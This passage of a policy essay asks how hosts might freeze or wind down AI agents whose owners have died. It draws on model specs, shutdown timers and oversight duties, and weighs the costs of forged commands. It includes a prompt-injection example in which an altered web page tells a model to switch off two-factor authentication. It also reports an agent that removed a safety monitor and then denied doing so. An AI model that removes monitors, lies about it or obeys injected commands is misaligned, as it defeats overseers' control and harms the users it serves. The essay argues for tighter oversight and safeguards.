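The constitution, as published in January 2026, also covers cases where that authority breaks down. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it, it should stop helping and become passive, but shouldn't resist being shut down. An owner's death is not much like a theft, because Anthropic is still there. But the principle suggests that a model without legitimate instructions should do less, and shouldn't look for someone else to obey. That supports freezing an abandoned agent more than directing one.

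OpenAI's 2025 rules nearly solved the problem without involving a host. They required an agent and its user to agree on the limits of a task, including what the agent could spend. Every agreement had to include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent would stop until somebody confirmed a new one. Only the original user or developer could approve changes, even if a change seemed to be in the user's interest. An agent that followed this rule would have stopped some time after the letting firm's owners died. But a program that calls the model afresh for every tenant's email might never pass the model a deadline set months earlier.

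The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a duty to support human oversight, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. The model must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them. If it disagrees, it should say so through a proper channel where there is one. A host whose contract lets it suspend an account has a good claim to be authorized to stop the agent, but not to give it new work.

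The agent might decide on a wind-down by itself after hearing that its owners were dead. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly cover, which describes this one fairly well. But the new rules, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, forbid the model to treat its guess about what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". A host couldn't get around this by appealing to the tenants' welfare, because OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own.

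The agent could still do the job more carefully, for example by asking for confirmation before a large payment. With both owners dead, no one would answer the request.

None of this guarantees how a model will behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A wind-down is therefore least reliable with the agents that most need controlling. A host that sees any sign of misbehavior should freeze the agent, even if that leaves the plumber unpaid.

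### Forged commands

Forged commands would be a different danger if agents did obey hosts. Perez warns that a system obeying any plausible command is as easy to hijack as to halt. This matters more for direction than for a freeze, because somebody who forges a direction can have the letting firm's rent sent to a new bank account, while a forged freeze can stop its repairs for a few days.

The channel for giving such orders would exist for every customer, including the living ones. In the earlier example, a host has 100,000 agents, and 500 of them lose their principals each year. If each wind-down saves 1,000 dollars, the yearly benefit is 500,000 dollars. If a thief who gets into the channel can take 10,000 dollars in rents and deposits from each agent, fifty thefts a year, or one for every 2,000 agents, would cancel that benefit.

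Stronger checks on the sender help, but they prove only that an order came from the host, not that the host had any right to give it. A dishonest employee at the host would pass every technical check. Blycha and colleagues make the same distinction about current technical standards for agents, which can show that a system authorized an action but not whether anyone had validly granted the legal authority for it.

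### Instructions the customer wrote in advance

A compromise between directing an agent and only stopping it is to let the host start a wind-down that the customer planned in advance. When customers choose an agent's restricted permissions at registration, as in the renewal procedure, they could also list the steps it should take if they disappear. The host could tell the agent to follow the list and could still freeze the agent, but it couldn't change the list.

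Google has offered something similar for personal accounts since 2013. Users of its Inactive Account Manager choose how long an account must go unused, from 3 to 18 months, before Google acts. Google can then notify people they have named, share chosen data with them, or delete the account. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which a choice made through such a tool generally overrides a will. That law covers who may see a person's data and doesn't authorize software to spend money, so applying the idea to agents is an inference.

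The letting firm's owners might have written:

- Take no new bookings, and cancel work that isn't urgent.
- Pay invoices already approved, up to 1,000 dollars in total.
- Return undisputed deposits to the accounts the tenants paid from.
- Send every tenant the emergency number and our accountant's address.
- Finish within 14 days, then stop.

OpenAI's 2025 rules let a developer's instruction give authority to something that would otherwise have none. The owners could therefore give the host authority to direct the agent by telling the agent to act on the host's signal.

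The signal should contain no text and should only be able to mean "start the list", so that an attacker has nothing to alter. In one example in the 2025 rules, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company's internal website, but an attacker has altered the page so that it says to switch off two-factor authentication. The model is supposed to notice and ask the user, but the letting firm's agent would have nobody to ask.

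Even a bare server could receive such a signal. AWS can take back some discounted servers when it needs the capacity, and programs on them can check for a two-minute warning. A host could use a similar notice with a longer deadline. The host wouldn't need to read the customer's disk or know what was on the list, so the method could also work with confidential computing. At the deadline, the host would freeze the server whether or not the agent had finished.

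The list also limits what a forger can do. By the earlier figures, a forged signal that the host reversed within a day would cost the tenants and living owners a total of 700 dollars. It would take more than 700 such forgeries a year to cancel the 500,000-dollar benefit, compared with 50 thefts through an open channel. This holds only if the list names the payees or ties payments to existing records. An instruction to "pay anyone we owe" would let a thief send an invoice the day before forging the signal.

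An owner may also come back during the wind-down. OpenAI's October 2026 rules cover a similar case, in which a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse later asks it for a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than order the cake at once or refuse. Likewise, if one of the letting firm's owners turned out to be alive and asked for a repair, the agent should ask whether to cancel the wind-down. It would need proof of identity before it resumed payments, because a thief could pretend to be a returning owner.

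The law would probably need to change. In common-law countries, authority to act for someone else usually ends when that person dies, and courts might treat an agent's preset instructions the same way. The problem is smaller if the customer is a company, because the company survives its owners. A list that gave money away after a death could also be invalid if it didn't meet the formal rules for a will. It would be safer to limit these lists to paying debts already due, sending messages and keeping records, and to protect by statute hosts that trigger them in good faith. If the estate might be insolvent, even the plumber's payment should wait for an administrator.

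Many customers will write nothing, or will write a list and let it go out of date. A host could ask for an update at each renewal, but customers who usually click through reminders will probably do the same here. It could also offer a standard list, but then the host would again be writing the instructions, and a customer who never opened the form has hardly agreed to them. A standard list should therefore not let the agent spend money. The letting firm's agent would be frozen, an automatic reply would give an emergency number, and a plumber would have to wait for the executor.
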